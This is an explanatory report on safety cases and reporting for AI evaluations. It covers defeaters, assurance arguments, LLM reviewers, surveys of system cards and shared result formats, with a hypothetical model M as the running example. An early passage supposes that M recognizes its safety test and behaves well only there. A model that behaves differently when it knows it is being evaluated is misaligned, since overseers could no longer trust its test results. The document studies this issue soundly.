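```
[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]
```

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for evidence that makes no difference, and negative for counterevidence. Suppose the evidence is that M passes its gate. A model with a true rate of 0.5% passes about 79% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 1% passes about 4% of the time. These two pass probabilities give a value of about 0.9.

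That figure applies to M's rate in the test. If M recognizes the test and behaves well in it regardless, it is equally likely to pass whether its rate in public use is above or below 1%, so the measure for the claim about public use is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend rough labels such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, because the probabilities are human judgments.

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they attack:

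- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For G3, it could be a fresh run with 40 prohibited answers in 2,000.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a grader that misses politely phrased help.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. The test could be accurate and still not support G3 if the public's requests differ from those in R-suite 4.

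Bloomfield and Rushby use only two of these terms, and count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

A falsifier is narrower than a defeater. M's developer named it in advance, with a number attached, and it challenges only the claim. If someone observes the falsifier, it becomes a rebutting defeater. Anyone can raise other defeaters at any time, and the developer may be able to answer them. A defeater that discredits the evidence or the inference leaves the claim unsupported, so the verdict is "undecided" instead of "contradicted".

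G4 shows why a safety case needs both falsifiers and defeaters. It has no falsifier, because no observation would prove that 1% is too high, but it can still have a defeater. If M gives prohibited help 0.55% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 200 times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer. Anyone defending the 1% limit would have to address that risk.

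Under Assurance 2.0, an argument succeeds when its authors have addressed every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to advanced AI. A case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The weak point is the search for defeaters, because a developer who thinks of only three and answers them can declare the case complete.

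Better records would at least let others judge the search for defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. They include who raised it and how, which version and operating conditions it applies to, what risk remains after mitigation, and what should prompt another review. A card is much like a claim record for a doubt. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet run a user study.

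### What software can check

Once a case is in a structured format, a program can find goals with no evidence beneath them, duplicate identifiers, and circular arguments in which two claims support each other. If the case stores a hash of the tested configuration, the program can also flag outdated evidence. These checks all concern the structure of the case.

Logical form is harder to check because someone must first translate the prose into a formal language. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a way to analyse Assurance 2.0 cases with the reasoning engine s(CASP). Such an engine can work out what follows from the encoded claims, but it can't check whether the encoding matches what the case's writers meant.

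No such check establishes that the evidence is relevant and sufficient. If M's developer attached a test of spelling accuracy to G3, the tree would still be well formed. Some researchers have tried to calculate a confidence score for the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which NASA published in 2016, found little evidence that any of the proposed techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of the techniques usually offered an example in which the technique produced a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or historical study.

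### Language models as authors and reviewers

Language models can read prose that other software can't, so researchers have tried using them for judgments that formal checks leave out. Yu and colleagues had four models review four published assurance cases on criteria such as syntax and soundness of argument. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, they produced 960 reviews.

The models' average scores were similar, but their individual ratings rarely agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. One model correctly flagged that an infusion pump's safety case had no support for its claim about overdoses. All four sometimes invented elements that weren't in the case. They also failed to list every duplicate identifier when asked to, a task a short script could do reliably.

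The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer of these errors. A longer-lasting problem is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case to check the reviews against, so one of them rated all the reviews by hand.

Experts may not agree on the correct answers either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two industrial cases, a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Two experts had scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a similar scale. At the low end, they gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), slightly less than the 57% expected by chance.

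Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to do the rating and reported an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.84. They trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored the same way, so it rates consistently, but its score doesn't show which expert was right when they disagreed.

Models can also write whole assurance cases. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, generated 70 for a wildfire monitoring system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Their generator searched the manufacturer's documents for evidence, and 307 of the 356 evidence items it produced (86.2%) cited a document. They note that this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They suggest that the other 49 items point to gaps in the documentation, though the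 search may have missed evidence that the documents contain.

They also trained a small model to judge whether one statement supports another. It was right on 88% of 24 pairs taken from an independent auditor's records. The product's owner, who was also a co-author, examined a sample of the model's predictions and judged only 42% of them technically correct. A test of 24 pairs is too small to explain the difference.

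*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, NASA, 2025) surveyed 14 earlier works and concluded that none had shown LLMs to be effective for these uses. Some studies tested models on notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce a published argument that may have been in its training data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

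Graydon and Lehman add that the hard part of writing a safety case is thinking about the system, which automation may tempt people to skip. Bloomfield (2025) suggests in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* that people may produce good cases because they struggle. If so, people who generate a case could know less about their system than if they had written the same words themselves.

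### Formal Safety Assertions

Other recent work keeps the automation but replaces free prose with measured properties. Xiaofei Zhao's AAAI 2026 paper, *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework. Its basic unit is the Formal Safety Assertion, a record with six fields: a property identifier, a description, a metric, a value, evidence and context.

In the paper's example, an image classifier keeps 85% accuracy under a standard set of attacks. The evidence field holds a hash of the model and the location of the test log, and the context field names the model design, dataset and software version. These fields cover much of what M's record covers. The six fields don't include a falsifier or an expiry date, and the gate is in a separate policy that takes many assertions as input.

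The framework's main addition is a set of rules for combining assertions:

- Propagation updates an assertion when its subject changes. If developers train a model on data free of personal information, the yes-or-no assertion about the data becomes a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract what it memorized.
- Aggregation combines parallel components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on answers, one possible rule gives the pair the lower score.
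- Dependency makes one assertion conditional on others. A chatbot counts as "truthful" only if its source data is accurate and its search finds the right documents.

A program can apply these rules automatically, but someone has to show that each rule is valid for the system in question. Taking the lower score, which Xiaofei Zhao calls conservative, can overestimate how often the two models succeed as a pair. The first model fails on 20% of inputs and the second on 40%. If those inputs don't overlap and a split vote counts as a failure, the pair succeeds on only 40% of inputs, while the rule assigns 0.6. In Assurance 2.0 terms, the rule needs a side claim about how the failures overlap.

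The framework's only test was a worked example of a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents at 95% accuracy and gains 2,000 at 80%, so the propagation rule computes a new accuracy of 92%. That figure is correct for the collection, but the chatbot could be less accurate if most users ask about the new documents. After release, monitoring finds that the factual error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The rate exceeds a 3% limit, which alerts the engineers, and it also exceeds 4%, so the system restores the previous version.

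The example shows how the parts fit together. Xiaofei Zhao presents it as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how often the framework would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The framework's rollback rule also ignores sampling error, which is the reason for M's statistical gate. For example, 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 are compatible with a true rate just under 4%.

Xiaofei Zhao proposes that a human expert review properties that are hard to measure and sign the review. The policy could require this signed review alongside the automated results. G4 in M's tree would need one.

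### A taxonomy of safety claims

Combining claims from different developers also requires some agreement on the types of claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and published a taxonomy in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (January 2026). The table applies the taxonomy's main claim types to M.

| Claim type | Meaning | Possible claim about M |
|---|---|---|
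| Absolute | Acceptably safe for a purpose | M 3.1 is acceptably safe for public chat |
| Marginal | At least as safe as a comparator | M 3.1 does no worse than M 3.0 on R-suite 4 |
| Constrained | Safe within stated limits | M 3.1 is safe for single-turn English requests |
| Envelope-constrained | Safe within tested limits, with a safe response outside them | M 3.1 passes unfamiliar requests to a person |
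| Control-based | Safe because of restrictions around the model | M 3.1 can't call tools in chat-default-14 |
| Intrinsic | Safe because of what the model itself can't or won't do | M 3.1 refuses class-R requests without filters |

The types can overlap. M's record makes a constrained claim, since it covers one configuration and one class of requests. It also mixes control-based and intrinsic safety, because the tested configuration included filters. The count of 11 prohibited answers leaves out any that the filters stopped. That number would matter if the developer later offered M without the filters, and finding it would require separate tests.

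Lee and colleagues found three recurring weaknesses in the literature. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe or setting a numerical limit. Many didn't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

The templates by Lee and colleagues require a statement of any comparator or threshold, the standards for evidence, and the changes that trigger a new check. They also envisage software that builds safety cases, a validator for regulators or accredited third parties, and a registry of approved versions. The validator would check completeness, consistency, and whether safety controls remain effective, though inspecting the file alone cannot establish that the controls still work.

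### The Nimrod safety case

Safety engineers have already seen a complete-looking case fail. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

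*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The review also criticised the yards-long GSN charts produced by consultants, and warned that starting from the goal "acceptably safe" could produce a self-fulfilling argument.

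Haddon-Cave objected to how the safety case had been carried out. In an extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concludes that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. His finding is sometimes presented instead as a verdict on safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, describes the inquiry as having named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident.

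Investigators in an inquiry like this can compare the safety case with the aircraft, show which hazards it missed, and ask the people who wrote it why. They can't learn from one crash how often safety cases fail. Nobody holds an inquiry into a fire that a good safety case prevented, so the successes go uncounted. Investigators who conclude that a better case would have prevented the loss are also judging events that didn't happen, and they already know where the fire started.

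### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the problem goes beyond careless work. Her *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) identifies confirmation bias as one of the problems. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and regulators who read the result may adopt the same way of thinking instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

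Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible risk but reject objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Peter Ladkin, writing on the System Safety Mailing List in 2014, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs wouldn't suffer from the same bias. The alternative to a safety case is usually another form of certification, which also depends on people's judgment. Assurance 2.0 treats confirmation bias as a risk too, and uses countercases and searches for defeaters to try to reduce it.

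It is much harder to establish whether any of this reduces accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established how effective most safety activities are, so safety cases aren't unusual in this respect. Accidents in these industries are rare, which limits what a comparison can show. Suppose two equally large fleets fly for a decade, and the one without safety cases loses ten aircraft while the one with them loses five. If both fleets had the same underlying risk, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The fleets would probably also differ in age, maintenance and regulation.

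Reviewers' performance would be quicker to measure than accident rates. Researchers could plant known flaws in safety cases and count how many the reviewers find, with and without a requirement to search for defeaters. Graydon and Lehman call for related experiments on how well people supervise arguments that a language model has written.

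## Surveys of what published AI evaluations leave out

Anyone writing M's record or its safety case from published documents would need those documents to state the scope, the evidence and the decision rule. Several teams have checked how much of this AI developers and testers publish. Scores are easy to find, but test conditions are often missing, and few documents state what result would have changed the conclusion.

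### The Evaluation Cards audit

The largest survey, in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software did the coding, combining results stored in a shared format with benchmark descriptions that a language model had extracted from papers and code repositories. It also reconciled the different names sources use for the same model. The list of fields to look for came mainly from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice.

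The software traces each score to a family of benchmarks, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as one index reported it. The resulting cards only show readers what is missing and give no grades.

The main findings use different denominators:

| Finding | Counted over | Result |
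|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting for a rerun is missing | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
| Completeness of documentation | 635 benchmarks, 28 fields each | Median 10.7% |
| Only one party reported a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
| Parties' scores differ by more than 5% | The other 1.8% of pairs, about 900 | 7.2% |
| Organizations' scores differ by more than 5% | 181 groups of results on one metric | 51.9% |

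For most benchmarks, the basic settings are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. M's record would fail this check because it names the configuration `chat-default-14` but gives neither setting. Benchmarks that test a model as an agent also need details such as the evaluation's plan and limits, both of which were missing every time.

On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers filled in 0.0%. The developers' figure may partly reflect how the scores reached the database, since some came from leaderboards, which could have dropped settings that a developer's own report states.

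The completeness figure needs more caution. A median of 10.7% equals three filled fields out of 28. The software found a matching benchmark description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none, and every field that relies on those descriptions would be blank. Someone who read the benchmark's original paper might be able to fill in many of those fields. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record and expect any platform with the same sources to find them. That may be right, but those sources cover only part of what has been published.

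The one party counted in the 98.2% figure is often an independent tester, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers test their own models. Results that came only from developers were most common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure is probably a poor guide to system cards, where developers often cite private tests that nobody else can run.

Of the 900 pairs with several reporters, 7.2% (about 65) had scores more than 5% apart. Of the 181 groups in which different organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) did. The most likely reason for the gap is that many of the 900 pairs contain no two scores on the same metric, so they could not show a disagreement. The 52% figure is therefore the better guide to how often organizations disagree when their scores can be compared, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative set. The 5%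 threshold also ignores sampling error, so chance could explain some of the differences.

The audit also covered preregistration, which means recording the methods and decision rules, with a date, before anyone has seen the results. The field for a link to a preregistration was empty for all 635 benchmarks, since it was reported as 0.0% filled and even one entry would round to 0.2%. Some evaluations may still have been preregistered, because the software may not try to fill this field. It doesn't try to fill another field in the same project-specific part of the schema, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, and that field was also 0.0% filled.

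### STREAM and three model reports

People can judge things that this software can't, such as whether an explanation is detailed enough. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reports of benchmark tests on chemical and biological misuse in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What a report should state, for example |
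|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, and what results would rule it in or out |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the prompting methods |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, with its uncertainty |
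| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it |

M's record would do well on the model version, the safeguards, the uncertainty and the falsifier, which the record's history dates to three weeks before the results. It would do badly on the rest of the list because it includes no explanation of what harm class R could lead to, no sample request, no description of how anyone checked the grader and no comparison of M with anything else.

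In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write STREAM, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They also sent their ratings to the companies for comment.

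They scored each criterion by its best treatment in any of the reports and found that 16 of 23 were at least partly met, eight of them fully. (The total is below 28 presumably because some criteria are alternatives, such as human or automated grading.) Individual tests met fewer criteria: the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

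One example shows how an omission can mislead. The o3 report used a version of a virology test with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which a model must select every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report named the version it used, but a reader who didn't know that the easier version might not distinguish the two models would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

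No report met the falsification criterion, which requires a report to state what evidence would have led to a different conclusion and whether the developer had preregistered it. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test but didn't state how the tests combined into a risk level. According to its safety policy, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance and uses them internally. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, while remaining free to revise it. That would be looser than M's gate but would give outsiders something to compare the actual results with.

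The sample is only three reports, all from spring 2025. Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. The survey also excluded red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people, which may be reported differently.

### The claims in GPT-5's system card

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) starts from the text of a published report, whereas STREAM starts from a list of what a report should contain. Two annotators went through the roughly 60-page card and marked every statement about a capability, the lack of one, or a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. They then worked out what requirement each statement seemed to address, and a third expert helped them reach agreement. This produced 74 claims and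 22 requirements, none of which the card states as requirements.

The claims are unevenly spread. Chemical and biological capability accounts for 29 of them, while the requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair" has one, a set of results from a single bias benchmark. The card doesn't define fairness. For another requirement, on emotional dependency, the card offers only a plan for future research and no evidence of how the system behaves.

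Khuu and colleagues also drew the argument for the chemical and biological requirement as a diagram, similar to the trees in the previous section. Half of the evidence in it concerned safeguards. The chemical part relied on the safeguards evidence and one threshold assessment, while the biological part had three further lines of argument. OpenAI's card covers both parts under one heading, so the difference is hard to see in the prose.

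The method depends heavily on how the annotators interpret the text. One of their requirements is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted this, since its safety policy tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability. Khuu and colleagues link every claim to its source text so others can check it, and they recommend interviewing the card's writers. They don't report how often the two annotators agreed before their meetings. Three specialists needed about ten hours of meetings to agree on the claims in one card, so a regulator could hardly do the same for every release. Most of this work would be unnecessary if developers listed their claims themselves.

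### Company scores and later system cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score in the 2025 edition was 40, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on basic information about their models. No developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This overlap matters for any claim based on a benchmark, because a model may have memorized the answers. But readers can't use a score for a whole company to judge whether a particular safety claim is well supported.

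Reporting has probably improved since these surveys. Reed and colleagues thought model reports were getting more detailed, but they didn't measure this. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another British group published their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe this as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe. But Anthropic redacted key sections, many of the capability tests relied on its internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Scoring the 2026 system cards against STREAM's criteria would show how much reporting has changed.

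### The Singapore case studies

The most direct evidence on decision rules is a review of all 29 published case studies from Singapore's AI assurance programme, in which specialist firms test other companies' AI applications. The review is reported in a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a charitable grants site, by the developer of a tool that timestamps pass criteria before a test. The developer reports that a reader could recover the decision rule in three of the 29 case studies, and that only one stated an explicit numeric threshold. The developer has publicly corrected an overstatement about that threshold, which is reassuring, but a low count still supports the request for up to $25,000 to develop the tool.

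Two of the case studies illustrate how the coding might work. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes a test of a hospital tool on about 100 colonoscopy and histopathology reports. It explains how the testers compared the tool's answers with experts' answers but gives no pass mark. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) covers an assistant for money-laundering investigators. It lists 400 sample narratives, 300 queries and the metrics, but it also gives no pass mark.

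The third, AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, is harder to classify. It refers to "predefined acceptance thresholds" for a recruitment tool but doesn't give them. It does give a rule for testing attacks on the tool. One successful attack counts as high risk and stops the testing for that category. Otherwise, testing continues until the testers are 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%, which takes 299 trials without a successful attack, by the same arithmetic as M's gate. Coders could disagree about whether this counts as a recoverable decision rule, because the overall thresholds are missing.

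These examples fit the developer's general finding, but they can't confirm the exact count. The total number of case studies is also slightly uncertain. The 2025 pilot matched 17 deployers with testers, and AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) mentions 13 more case studies, so the total would be 30 if every pilot project published one.

### Not published and not done

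A missing pass mark could mean that nobody set one, or that the testers kept it private. The Singapore programme's rules make the second explanation plausible. AI Verify Foundation's brief for participants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), asks them to publish the thresholds they used to tell good results from bad, but keeps the results confidential to the deployer and the tester. Unlike the missing results, the missing thresholds therefore look like a failure to follow the brief, at least in the later round. The brief came out after the pilot, so it may not have applied to the hospital tool or FinMate.

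The Manifund page reports a related objection from an assurance firm, which told the developer that the firm's own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If that is common, many of the 26 case studies without a recoverable rule may have had one in a private contract. A reader still can't check a private rule, but it would be wrong to conclude that the testers chose the pass mark after seeing the results.

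Claim records could show this difference. A field might hold "not done", "done but withheld" or "not applicable", and name any independent party that has seen the withheld material. Similarly, STREAM already lets a developer that leaves out details for security reasons get credit by including a statement from an independent party that has seen them. An empty field should be the least informative option, because it could mean any of these or that the software failed to find the answer.

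### Whether fuller reporting makes systems safer

These surveys coded documents and did not measure harm. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the underlying evaluation. A developer could describe a weak test in full or publish only one sentence about an excellent one.

Comparing the incident records of developers with full and sparse reports wouldn't show whether fuller reporting makes systems safer. The developers who report most may also have larger safety teams, which could make their systems safer regardless of reporting. Or they may report most about their most dangerous models, which would make full reporting look harmful.

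Khuu and colleagues chose the GPT-5 card partly because it was OpenAI's last before a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life. The card's section on emotional dependency offered no evidence. However, the lawsuit concerns conversations with an earlier model, so better documentation in the GPT-5 card could not have affected them.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed people who liked their cards, including one who said the cards saved a huge amount of time, but nobody has yet tested whether the cards lead to better decisions. The planted-flaw experiment suggested for safety cases would work here too. One group of regulators or buyers would read a sparse report of a flawed test, and another group would read a full one.

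## Shared result formats and repeatable evidence

The Evaluation Cards audit could combine results from 30 organizations because contributors had already put them into one format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes that format and its public database. With a shared format, software can read results from many sources without a custom program for each. Making a test repeatable is harder, because whoever reruns it needs the exact setup and usually the model as well.

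### One result, block by block

An Every Eval Ever record is a JSON file about one test run of one model. For M's test of 2,000 requests, a shortened version might look like this, with an invented temperature and answer length that M's claim record left out:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "r-suite-4/exampledev/M-3.1/1793577600",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1793577600",
  "source_metadata": {
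    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "..."},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "exampledev/M-3.1",
    "inference_platform": "exampledev"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "R-suite 4",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {"lower_is_better": true},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.0055},
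    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 2048}
    }
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {"checksum": "9b07...e4"}
}
```

The source block records who ran the test and where the result came from. Here `first_party` means the developer tested its own model, and `evaluation_run` means the record comes from a test run. A score copied from a paper or leaderboard would have the value `documentation` instead of `evaluation_run`.

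The model block identifies the model and whether the tester used it through a company's online service or on local hardware. The access method matters because the same model files can give different answers on different services. The settings block (`generation_config`) holds the temperature, maximum answer length and similar choices. M's safety filters would probably have to go into the free-form `additional_details` field.

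The results block has one entry per metric. The field `lower_is_better` lets software treat 0.0055 as a good score for M, even though it would be a very bad score on a maths test. Metrics also need exact definitions, because "success over three tries" could mean succeeding at least once or succeeding every time. An agent that succeeds in 69% of its attempts will succeed at least once in three tries 97% of the time, but will succeed in all three only 33% of the time. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) gives almost the same pair of figures for one agent.

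The last block is an optional companion file in which each line contains the prompt, answer and score for one request. The main record stores a hash of this file. An outsider could use the file to regrade all 2,000 of M's answers without access to M.

None of the blocks has a field for a falsifier, a gate or an expiry date, and the schema forbids unknown fields at the top level. M's developer could put them in `additional_details`, but the validator would have no rule for them there. It would be cleaner for M to have a separate claim record that holds the claim, scope, falsifier and gate, and cites the result record as evidence.

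### Submitting and correcting results

Few people would retype old results by hand, so the project supplies converters for the logs of three widely used harnesses, the programs that put test questions to a model and score its answers. The three are Stanford's HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Contributors have added more converters for public leaderboards.

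Converting results to a shared format involves more than renaming fields. HELM splits each run across several files that the converter has to combine, and Inspect names the same model differently depending on the service that ran it. A converter can also introduce errors. If the LM Evaluation Harness log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer as incorrect. On a maths test, that makes the model look worse than it is. On a safety test where 1 means a prohibited answer, every ungraded answer would count as safe.

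A validator then checks that the required fields are present and have permitted types and values. It warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them, and a maintainer reviews each submission. These steps check format and some consistency, but nobody reruns the test, and Batzner and colleagues expect some errors to get through.

Accepted records are permanent, because changing one would undermine any analysis that relied on it. To fix a typo, a contributor submits a new record, and the old one gets a `superseded_by` field pointing to it. A record based on faulty data stays in place with a `retracted` flag and a short reason. If a developer objects that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, maintainers can mark the record as disputed and invite a new one, but they won't decide which of two valid runs is correct. These rules are a proposal, since no dispute had yet arisen.

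If a record is signed, as M's is, adding `superseded_by` to the file breaks its signature. The note would have to sit outside the signed part, for instance in the registry's own index.

Corrections also have to reach the places where people look up models. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies scores to model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If a page already has a different score for the same test, the tool flags the conflict. But the page's owner can hide scores that other people submit, so an unwelcome result might remain in the database but not appear on the page.

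### Should a record with gaps be valid?

By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results in 31 source formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model count is probably too high, because the list of the 25 most-tested models includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice each, once with hyphens and once with spaces.

The database grew this large partly because it accepts partial records. Over 98% of its results don't identify the service that ran the model. If the schema had required that field, the database would hold only about 2,400 results. Most of the missing details probably can't be recovered, since 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers. Rejecting those papers' scores would not have improved their documentation, and it would have wasted the money already spent on producing them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning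 everything would cost roughly $220,000 at mid-range prices and $370,000 at high prices, not counting agent tests or human graders.

The argument for a strict schema is that a developer who can leave out an awkward setting and still get a valid record has little reason to include it. Readers may also take "valid" to mean more than it does. For example, the schema requires the record's creation date but not the test date, so a valid record could rest on a test of unknown age.

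An archive can accept any record and show which fields are missing, which preserves old results for research. At a release gate, a regulator or buyer can be stricter and refuse to rely on a record until certain fields are complete. For M, those would include the test date, the configuration, the grader and the companion file.

### How the setup changes the score

LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, has two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 63.7 with HELM's test code and 48.8 with the EleutherAI harness. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced such disagreements to different versions of the test code, including these two and UC Berkeley's original. Both scores are valid records in Every Eval Ever, and the harness field shows which code produced each one.

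Results vary partly because harnesses read answers differently. Some have the model write A, B, C or D, while others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such differences by testing the major models in the same way and publishing every prompt and prediction, although the Claude models still needed different prompts.

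The gap can be larger with agents, because the software around a model also controls what information the model keeps. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

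The results for the previous model show the difference between the setups most clearly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and three of those levels are shown here.

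| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard harness, the score differs by 45 percentage points between low and maximum effort, while in the adapted harness the effort setting hardly matters. A record that omitted either the harness or the effort setting would leave the score unexplained.

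OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about which setup was fair. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and compacting the context had tripled its score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups and labels each one.

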